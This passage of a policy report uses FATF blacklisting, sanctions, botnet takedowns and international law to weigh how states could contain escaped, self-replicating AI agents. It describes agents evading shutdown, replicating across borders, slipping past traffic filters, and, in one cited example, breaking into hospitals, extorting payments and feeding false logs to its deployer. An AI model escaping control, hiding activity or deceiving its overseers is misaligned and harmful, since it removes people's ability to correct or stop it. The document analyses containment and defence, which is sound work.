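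Until October 2024, FATF concentrated on jurisdictions with financial sectors of at least $5 billion. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries, and others with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It leaves the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and it can give them two years instead of one to improve before listing them.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco on 30 October, and mentions no additions. That leaves these lists:

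| List | Jurisdictions after the October 2026 plenary |
|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |
| Black list, with enhanced due diligence | Myanmar |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen |

FATF does not always escalate after threatening to. In June it said it would consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country made no further progress by October, but it left Myanmar's status unchanged that month. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

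### How banks and investors impose the cost

In its *grey list* (2026), FATF asks other countries only to take a country's listing into account when they assess risk. It does not call for enhanced due diligence on listed countries, and it says that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers.

Banks often go further because they stand to lose more from dealing with a launderer than they could earn in a small foreign market. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money. Suppose a bank earns $200,000 a year from the correspondent account of a bank in a small country, and estimates a one in 10,000 chance each year that the account will lead to a $1 billion fine. The expected fine is $100,000 a year, so the account is worth keeping. If grey-listing raises the chance to three in 10,000, the expected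 fine rises to $300,000 a year and the bank is better off closing the account.

Governments add to the pressure by writing the lists into their own laws. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British firms must apply enhanced checks to anyone established in a black-listed country. Until 30 June 2026, the duty also covered grey-listed countries. Britain has removed this one source of automatic pressure on them, but firms must still apply the checks wherever they judge the risk of laundering to be high.

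This division of labour avoids a problem with ordinary sanctions. Each government would prefer others to give up their trade with the offender while it keeps its own, so states undersupply sanctions, which are themselves a public good. A bank closes a risky account to protect itself, so it has no reason to wait for other banks.

Threatening a country can also cost less than paying it. In the three-country game, the state that profited from agents would lose 16 by making the effort that was best for the group. If it would lose 20 by staying on a list, it would do better to comply, and A and B would then have nothing to pay. The penalty also resembles payment by results, because it ends once the country has done what its action plan requires.

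### Does listing change laws and capital flows?

Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, used survival analysis to compare how soon listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires. Listed countries did so faster than similar unlisted ones. The effect was larger in countries that depended more on international markets, which supports her explanation that governments were responding to banks and investors.

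An action plan also specifies which laws a government should pass, so some of the difference could come from guidance rather than pressure. In her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse adds interviews with officials and bankers, and evidence that foreign banks lend less to banks in listed countries. She calls the process "unofficial market enforcement" because FATF does not order most of it.

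Pakistan is a good test of whether listing can change a reluctant state's behaviour. FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018 after the United States nominated it over terrorist financing. Pakistan's security services had long tolerated some of the armed groups concerned. In February 2020, days before a FATF plenary, a Pakistani court imprisoned Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. Saeed founded the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan completed the 34 actions FATF required and left the list in October 2022. For much of this time it was also short of foreign currency and negotiating with the IMF, so it had unusually strong reasons to care what lenders thought.

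Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from other influences on investment, they used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for. They estimate that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, which would be $3.8 billion a year in a $50 billion economy. They also estimated the effect on each type of inflow separately, and found falls of 3.0% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for shares and bonds, and 3.6% for other flows such as bank loans.

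Other researchers have found much smaller effects, or none. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. They found that listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. Kudrle (2009), in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?*, found no consistent effect on banking in the havens that FATF and others had listed around 2000. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, also found no general effect on cross-border bank flows.

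These results conflict less than they seem to, because a bank can keep making payments for a country's exporters while investors delay building a factory there, and some depositors may even prefer a secretive haven. But 7.6% of GDP is a very large effect for a list that imposes almost no requirements, and a country that FATF lists often has other troubles that discourage investors and are hard to control for. Listing probably costs most countries something, though perhaps less than the IMF paper suggests. A finance minister does not know in advance which estimate will be right, and the fear of a large loss may be enough to get a law passed.

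### Laws on paper and criminals stopped

Passing the required laws is much easier than catching launderers. In a 2022 report on its own standards, FATF found that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. About half had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were using them effectively.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this directly for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). A shell company has no real business, and it is very useful to a launderer if nobody can trace it to its owner. FATF's standards require firms that set up companies to identify their clients. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to start a company and keep it confidential, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in about 180 countries.

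The researchers varied the emails at random. Some of the supposed customers came from rich countries with little corruption, others from countries known for corruption or terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them. In 48% of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties.

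The firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company:

| Where the firms were | Firms to approach before one offers an untraceable company |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | About 25 |
| Developing countries | About 12 |
| Rich countries | About 8 |

American firms were among the most willing to set up a company without identifying the customer. Some firms that replied by email might have asked for documents before completing a sale, but that applies to firms everywhere, so it does not easily explain the gap between havens and rich countries. The most likely explanation is that havens had tightened their supervision after a decade of pressure from blacklists, while the countries that ran the lists had not put such pressure on themselves. If so, the experiment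 is evidence that listing can change what firms do, but also that it had missed some of the weakest links.

A broader measure is the share of criminal money that governments seize, which is very small. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1%. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol put the global share at about 0.1% and calculated that banks and other firms spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover.

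Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out crimes that people did not commit because laundering the proceeds had become too difficult or expensive. Even so, after more than three decades of common standards, nearly all criminal money still gets through. A containment system that removed 1% of escaped agents would hardly slow their growth, no matter how many countries had passed the right laws.

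### Three criticisms and FATF's replies

Developing countries complain that powerful countries are never on the list. Of the 65 jurisdictions that FATF listed between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7 and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. During a review of its procedures that began in 2019, FATF considered putting members under review for a single low effectiveness grade. The United States would have met that test in 2016 because it did not require companies to disclose their real owners. Britain supported the idea, but FATF decides by consensus, and a few objections blocked it.

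Giles Thomson, who led the British delegation, doubted at the time that FATF had a "real hook" to make large countries fix serious problems in one or two areas. FATF has since appointed him president until June 2028 (FATF, 2026).

FATF replies that it assesses members by the same standards as other countries and that its new criteria give them priority for review. Its listings partly support this. South Africa, a member, was on the grey list from 2023 to 2025, and the list has recently included Monaco and Kuwait. But listing a country still requires consensus under the new criteria. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put Russia on either list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. In March 2025 the United States exempted American companies from a law that would have required them to report their owners, and FATF did not list the country.

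Another objection is that poor states bear most of the harm. When foreign banks close accounts, migrants pay more to send money home, and charities struggle to pay their staff. A poor government may also have more urgent uses for its few trained investigators. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines. Armed gangs control most of its capital, and listing cannot give it a working court system.

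FATF answers that it discourages banks from cutting off whole countries and asks governments to protect remittances and humanitarian payments. Its longer deadlines for the poorest countries should also help. But FATF cannot control how private banks react, and their overreaction is part of what makes listing effective, because governments would have less reason to leave the grey list if banks treated it as mildly as FATF asks.

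The lists work least well on states that already have few financial connections to lose. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, but reports that the country has increased its links with the international financial system. North Korea also steals cryptocurrency, which it can do without a correspondent bank account. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

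Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 and has still not completed most of it. American sanctions already keep most foreign banks away, so leaving the black list would not bring many of them back. In the three-country game, a penalty of 20 is enough to get a state to comply if it would lose 16 by doing so, but not if earlier sanctions have left it with only 5 to lose.

The best defence of FATF's blacklist is that countermeasures also protect other countries. In its statement on North Korea, FATF asks countries to guard their own banks, which they can do whether or not North Korea changes. This is a good argument for blacklisting as a means of suppression, but it gives little reason to expect elimination, because years of listing have had the least effect on the three countries now on the blacklist.

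### Which conditions containment already meets

Listing states worked where governments had agreed on a standard, a credible body publicly judged their compliance, every state needed a service that others could withhold, and private firms had their own reasons to withhold it. The comparison with AI containment below is an inference, since nobody has tried listing states for sheltering AI agents.

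There is no agreed standard for dealing with escaped agents, although researchers have proposed international bodies that would certify or list states based on how they govern AI. A containment standard could be fairly short, perhaps requiring only the rental records, disconnection powers and fast shutdown orders that weak states would need help to introduce. Assessors could check these without seeing any company's model weights, so China's main objection to verification would not apply. They would still have to examine hosting records and police work, which many governments would resist.

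No organisation publicly judges countries on containment either. FATF's method would be far too slow once agents were loose. It grey-listed Bosnia and Herzegovina 18 months after the country's evaluation, whereas in the earlier model a single copy's descendants could fill a refuge in about 66 days. Assessors would therefore have to judge countries' preparations before any outbreak. *Global Shell Games* suggests a better way than reading laws. Testers could rent servers under false names in every country, including rich ones, run harmless test programs on them as a donor's inspectors might, and publish the results.

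FATF's lists threaten a country's access to international payments, above all in dollars. Almost every government needs that access, including one that shelters agents, so a containment list could use the same threat. Computing offers less reliable leverage. A few companies supply most advanced chips, but cutting off the supply would put little pressure on a state whose agents run on television boxes. Withholding software updates, which every country needs, would leave the state's machines unpatched and make it a better refuge for agents.

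Banks respond to FATF's lists because regulators can fine them or take away their licences. Cloud companies and internet providers could put similar pressure on countries that tolerate self-replicating agents, but they do not yet face a comparable penalty for doing business there. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which would at least give them records to check.

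Even with such duties, firms would withdraw most readily from the countries where they earn the least. A bank can drop an account worth $200,000 a year in a small island state, but no large bank or cloud company would leave the United States or China because of a poor containment rating. Those two countries have most of the data centres that could run the most capable agents.

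## Isolating a state that shelters agents, or acting on its territory

Some governments might keep sheltering agents no matter what help or money other countries offered. Other countries could then try to isolate such a state, or could remove the agents from its machines themselves.

### Punishment and quarantine

Countries can exclude a state from finance, trade or computer networks as a punishment, to make its government change its mind. They can also do it as a quarantine, to reduce the number of copies of the agents that get out, whatever the government decides. Freezing the bank accounts of a president's family is purely a punishment, since it does not stop agents from leaving, while filtering the traffic on a country's undersea cables is mainly a quarantine.

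How long to isolate a state depends on whether the aim is to punish its government or to quarantine the agents. Punishment gives the government a reason to cooperate only if it ends once the government cooperates, even if some copies of the agents are still running. A quarantine has to last as long as copies keep spreading from the state, even if a new, friendly government takes over. If the government is unable to remove the agents, punishing it achieves nothing, but a quarantine still protects other states.

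A punishment must also hurt the state more than cooperating would, and sanctions often don't. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Gary Hufbauer and colleagues) rates about a third of the cases since 1914 as at least partly successful, and about half of the cases with modest aims. The political scientist Robert Pape had earlier re-examined 40 cases that a previous edition counted as successes and agreed with only five. Deleting agents might be a modest demand for a government that merely tolerates them, but not for one whose intelligence service uses them.

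A quarantine has a more predictable effect. In the main example of the earlier model, 100 arrivals a day from the refuge kept 1,000 copies running in the rest of the world. If a quarantine stops half the outgoing copies, the outside population also halves:

| Share of outgoing copies stopped | Arrivals per day | Outside population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
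| 99% | 1 | 10 |

Without a quarantine, the other countries would have to raise their removal rate from 0.24 to 0.34 to halve the population. But at a removal rate of 0.10, the outside population would keep growing, and halving the arrivals would delay that growth by only about 17 days. The quarantine also leaves all 10,000 copies in the refuge running, so it helps with suppression but cannot achieve elimination.

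### What other countries could withhold

| What they withhold | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | How agents or the state could replace it | Harm to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and companies in a few allied countries | Over years | Smuggled or older chips, household devices | Less computing for research and business |
| Cloud services | A few large companies, mostly American or Chinese | Within hours or days | Accounts in other names, local servers | Hospitals, schools and firms lose software and data |
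| Payments | Banks, payment networks and the governments that regulate them | Within days or weeks | Cryptocurrency, rival networks, stolen computing power | Costlier imports and money transfers |
| Trade in general | The state's trading partners | Over months or years | Smuggling, partners that ignore the embargo | Shortages and unemployment |
| Network routes | Cable owners, internet carriers and neighbouring states | Within minutes or days | Satellites, other carriers, disks carried by hand | Loss of communications and security updates |

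Few companies make advanced chips, so a chip embargo is relatively easy to organise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes one in which governments agree on a shared list of controlled chips, and each country's export agency grants or refuses licences according to buyer, purpose and quantity. However, an embargo only limits a refuge's growth, because the chips already there keep working. If a tenth of them failed each year, their number would take more than six years to halve. Under the proposal, governments could also cut violators off from updates to their chips' built-in software, but doing this to a refuge would backfire, as withholding any security update would.

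The embargo is also vulnerable to weak links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that shared export controls are difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break them. Smugglers also evade these controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 advanced AI chips had been smuggled into China the year before, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to run the 10,000 copies in the model.

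Cloud companies can act much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Employees lost access to their email, Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Cutting off a whole country would also cut off its hospitals, and agents could still rent servers through accounts registered in other countries. Cloud companies would therefore probably do more good by checking every customer's identity than by refusing all customers from one country.

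Countries that fear being cut off also have a reason to become less dependent. When American export controls forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the move "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. The suspension was brief, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that it confirmed Europe's worries about relying on American AI. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models of their own. If they did, the United States would have less to withhold from them, and agents could escape from more laboratories.

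In March 2022 the European Union gave the payment-messaging network SWIFT ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks. A similar measure against a state that shelters agents would put pressure on its government and help contain the agents, because they would find it harder to pay for servers there with money earned abroad. Agents that could not transfer enough to cover the rent would have to shut down or steal computing power, but those already running on hijacked machines would be unaffected.

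A general trade embargo harms the most people and is the measure least targeted at agents. The United Nations embargo on Iraq, which began in 1990, contributed to severe shortages of food and medicine, yet Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion of 2003. The embargo did help prevent Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes, but those programmes needed imported parts, whereas agents that already have computers need very few imports.

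Controlling network routes is the most direct form of quarantine, but it is hard to do completely. When the American carriers Cogent and Lumen stopped serving Russia in March 2022, other carriers took over the traffic. Even North Korea, which has very few connections, has links through China and Russia, so a quarantine would need both countries' help. Small islands are easier to isolate, but their residents would suffer badly. After a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's international cable in January 2022, its main island went without a normal connection for five weeks.

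Filtering traffic would do less damage than cutting it off. Carriers could let through email, payments and security updates while blocking break-in attempts and unexplained transfers of very large files. But agents that download their weights from a public site need to send only a small program abroad. They could also hide their location by renting household connections in other countries, as customers of the XCPE botnet did. A filter might therefore stop half the outgoing copies more easily than 99% of them.

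The prospect of isolation can also discourage governments from reporting agents. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects similar treatment might keep an outbreak of agents secret until it has spread. A quarantine will discourage reporting less if it is narrow, has a published end condition and comes with help.

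### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Governments could also agree in advance on which countries to exclude and why. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to certify that countries regulate AI adequately. Like FATF, it would assess a country's laws and whether they work in practice, and would leave national authorities to regulate individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

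FATF leaves most of the punishment to banks, whereas in this scheme governments would write it into their trade laws. Trager and colleagues also suggest making those laws a condition of certification. Suppose a country earns $100 million a year by selling chips to an uncertified state, and $2 billion by selling AI products to members. If enforcement is voluntary, the country has little reason to give up the chip sales. If continuing them would lose it its certificate and put the $2 billion at risk, it has a strong reason to stop. Enforcement would then be the default, and countries would have to organise to avoid it.

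This works only while the market inside the scheme is large. If a major economy left, membership would be worth less to the rest, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few such departures could set off a cascade. However, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in others.

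The scheme is mainly meant for the development of advanced AI and would only partly fit escaped agents. One version would require licences for training models with more than about 10²⁴ calculations and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to refuse unlicensed AI firms and report certain uses. This could help to prevent a release and to trace copies. But 10,000 copies could run in ten data centres of 1,000 chips each without any needing a licence, and television boxes would be far below the limit. The scheme also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so it would not cover a state that used agents for spying.

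It would be more useful for states that are willing but unable to act. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies on behalf of any government that asks, which would spare poor countries much of the cost of running their own regulator. To help contain agents, the same service could check hosting companies' records and measure how quickly they remove a harmless test program.

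No such organisation exists, though later proposals and policies have adopted parts of the idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to states that did not comply with an international agency's safeguards.

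The United States has twice considered attaching conditions to chip exports. A January 2025 rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, with higher limits for some that accepted security conditions. Washington withdrew the rule that May, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the government was willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance. According to press reports summarised by Fudan University, the Commerce Department was considering licences in March 2026 that would depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. It withdrew the plan before issuing it.

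International support has grown since the summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Testing might prevent some releases, but it would not give anyone the power to remove copies from a country that refuses to act.

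### Cleaning machines in another country

A capable state can often act on a weaker state's territory with its consent. In 2023, US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, sent teams on 22 missions to 17 countries whose governments had invited them to search networks for intruders. The teams publish some of the malware they find, which helps protect other countries too. A government that deliberately shelters agents would not invite such a team. Foreign governments could still publish free tools that machine owners there could use to detect and remove the agents, unless the authorities blocked access to the tools.

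Police have also remotely removed malware from computers in other countries. Emotet was a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. It infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, when authorities in eight countries took over its servers. German police used the servers to send the infected computers a file that made Emotet delete itself on 25 April 2021. The operation kept Emotet inactive for about ten months. In November another criminal botnet began installing a new version, and by the following March researchers at Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries.

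French police took more care to obtain consent when they acted against PlugX, a spying tool linked to China. One version was still spreading through USB drives long after its operators had abandoned it. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the internet address that this version contacted for instructions, and saw infected machines in about 170 countries. In 2024 Sekoia and the police let each government decide whether machines in its country should be sent a command that deleted the program. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed interest in the clean-up, and ten went ahead. The campaign targeted about 5,500 internet addresses. Any USB drive that remained infected could spread the program again.

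Asking for consent left out most of the affected countries, even though few governments could have wanted to keep PlugX. Agents would be harder to remove by either method, because both operations relied on infected machines contacting a central server, and an agent that carries its own model may not contact one. A foreign police force might have to find and break into each machine separately. It would also have to act quickly. German police waited almost three months before deleting Emotet, partly to give owners time to look for other malware. Agents that doubled every five days would double 17 times in that period.

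### What international law allows

A case from 1946 closely resembles the problem of removing agents from another country. Mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and cut loose 22 mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. But it also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines itself. The Court ordered Albania to pay compensation but imposed no penalty on Britain beyond declaring that it had broken the law.

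The duty in the Corfu Channel case depends on what a state knows. A state that has not noticed agents on its territory is probably not breaching it, so a foreign government strengthens its legal position by telling that state's authorities which machines to examine. A state that knows about the agents but lacks the means to remove them may not be in breach either, if it does what it reasonably can. Under voluntary United Nations norms adopted in 2015, states should also respond to requests for help against cyberattacks from their territory. Just Security argues that governments should not overlook such existing law and norms while negotiating new AI agreements.

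Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, an operation can do so by infringing the state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government. Breaking into a private computer in the other state and disabling it might do the first, and conducting a police operation there might do the second. States disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule of its own in cyberspace, and the British government has argued that it is not.

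Even if deleting copies abroad would normally be illegal, a state might have an excuse. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the usual ones in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The first is a countermeasure, in which an injured state temporarily ignores one of its obligations to the wrongdoer in order to make it comply. The injured state must normally ask the wrongdoer to comply first, and its response must be proportionate and must not involve force. A state could use this excuse for acting against a government that knowingly shelters agents, but not against one that has done nothing wrong.

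Necessity is the remaining excuse for action against a state that is merely unable to act itself. The action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. The acting state must also not have contributed to the danger. If the United States claimed necessity after agents escaped from an American laboratory it had chosen not to regulate, other governments could argue that it failed this last condition.

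The rules on military force are stricter. The UN Charter forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto authorisation. Whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", under a test the International Court of Justice set out in 1986. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) observes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States also judge force in cyberspace mainly by its consequences. By that standard, agents that shut down a country's hospitals might carry out an armed attack even if nobody intended it, while agents that stole some passwords would not.

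Even then, states disagree about whether one may use force on the territory of another that did not direct the attack. The United States claims this right when the other state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the threat, and used that reasoning to justify its strikes on the Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject this claim. Legal writers have only recently turned to escaped agents. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, 2026) examines how the law applies to using force against them.

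Governments could also break these rules by accident. Van Benthem considers a case in which a state uses an AI model to defend itself and the model interferes with another state's sovereignty without its deployers' knowledge. A government that sent its own agents to hunt escaped ones would run this risk constantly, because its agents would have to follow their targets across borders.

### Whether a strong state could stop agents at home

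A state that proposes to shut down agents abroad ought to be able to do so on its own territory. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that if the United States learned tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity quickly enough.

They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, on which cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise:

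| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
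| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | They miss one of many connections, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut off the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

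The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous system in a known place, because in an extreme emergency officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In one example, a company rents space in a data centre for an agent built on another firm's model. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments from them. It also gives false logs to the company, which sees nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot control the agent. If the firms involved do not act voluntarily, the government's most realistic option is a court order.

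Cutting a data centre's power is an unreliable backup, even with an order. Colgan and colleagues report two recent cases where data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on their own generators. They also point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites where an agent could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have trained it.

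They limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly move elsewhere, and accept that pulling the plug would probably fail against agents that can. In Palisade's experiments, each copy took roughly 50 minutes. At that speed, an agent could in principle move 86 times if a court took three days to issue an order.

The United States could therefore become an unintended refuge despite having some of the world's best security specialists. Agents there would have far more powerful computers than in the poor states people usually worry about. Other countries could hardly punish it by withholding chips or cloud services, since American companies supply most of them. They would also have good reason to reject American demands for shutdown powers that the United States itself lacks. Congress could create such powers, but Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals deal with who should decide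 to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

### The case for force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humanity, would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues for enforcing a worldwide ban. According to the page, no government that understood the danger would want to break the ban, because it would be risking its own destruction. If a government failed to understand, a coalition including the United States, China and Russia could warn that it would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives. If the warning failed, the coalition might have to use military force. The page cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a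 precedent.

Part of this argument applies to escaped agents. A small state would find it hard to ignore a joint warning from the United States and China, and a clear warning reduces the chance of a war by miscalculation. But a warning can influence only a government that is able to comply. The case for force also rests on the claim that the alternative is extinction. Few people would start a war over a refuge that keeps about 1,000 copies of a small model running in the rest of the world, though it would be a serious crime problem.

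It is also unclear how much a strike would achieve. Suppose bombing destroys a data centre that holds 90% of the refuge's computing capacity. The refuge could then hold 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, and the population outside would fall from 1,000 to 100. A quarantine that stopped 90% of outgoing copies would reduce the outside population just as much without killing anyone. If the refuge had enough spare machines elsewhere, the remaining copies could return to their old number in about 17 days. Bombing would be useless against agents spread across household devices.

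The Iranian precedent looks worse now than it did in 2025, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, eight months after the limited strike. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* treats the two as stages in an escalating American policy, and cites reports that a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed nearly a hundred children. This is an opinion piece by a critic of the war, and a strike on a data centre would not necessarily escalate in the same way. Still, a government that planned a single limited strike could not count on the other side not to escalate.

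Force can also make a government more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack had pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. A state that had merely tolerated agents might respond to an attack by starting to use them as weapons. If it had hidden copies of the agents' weights beforehand, the attacker could not be certain of destroying them all.

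States that act against a suspected host might also target the wrong country. Hugging Face did not know who was behind the intrusion in July 2026 until OpenAI told it. EJIL: Talk! describes other cases from the same year. OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring, which the public learned about only in September, and one hacked an Australian government website. If two states were hostile, one could easily mistake such an intrusion for an operation by the other's government. Agents can also route their attacks through captured machines in a third country, and a government that wanted to harm a rival could deliberately route attacks through the rival's country so that it was blamed.

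Even a correctly aimed strike could make other states less willing to cooperate with the attackers. Neighbouring states might stop sharing network records for fear that they would be used to choose the next target, and a government that discovered agents might keep the discovery secret instead of asking for help. Other countries would then hear about outbreaks later, when there were many more copies to remove.

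Force would be easier to justify if agents in a refuge were improving so quickly that other countries would soon be unable to suppress them. A quarantine would then delay them only briefly, and waiting could be more dangerous than a war. But an attack would help only if the agents still depended on a few large sites and had not already spread abroad. The attackers would have to establish both facts even though the country refused to let them inspect its machines.
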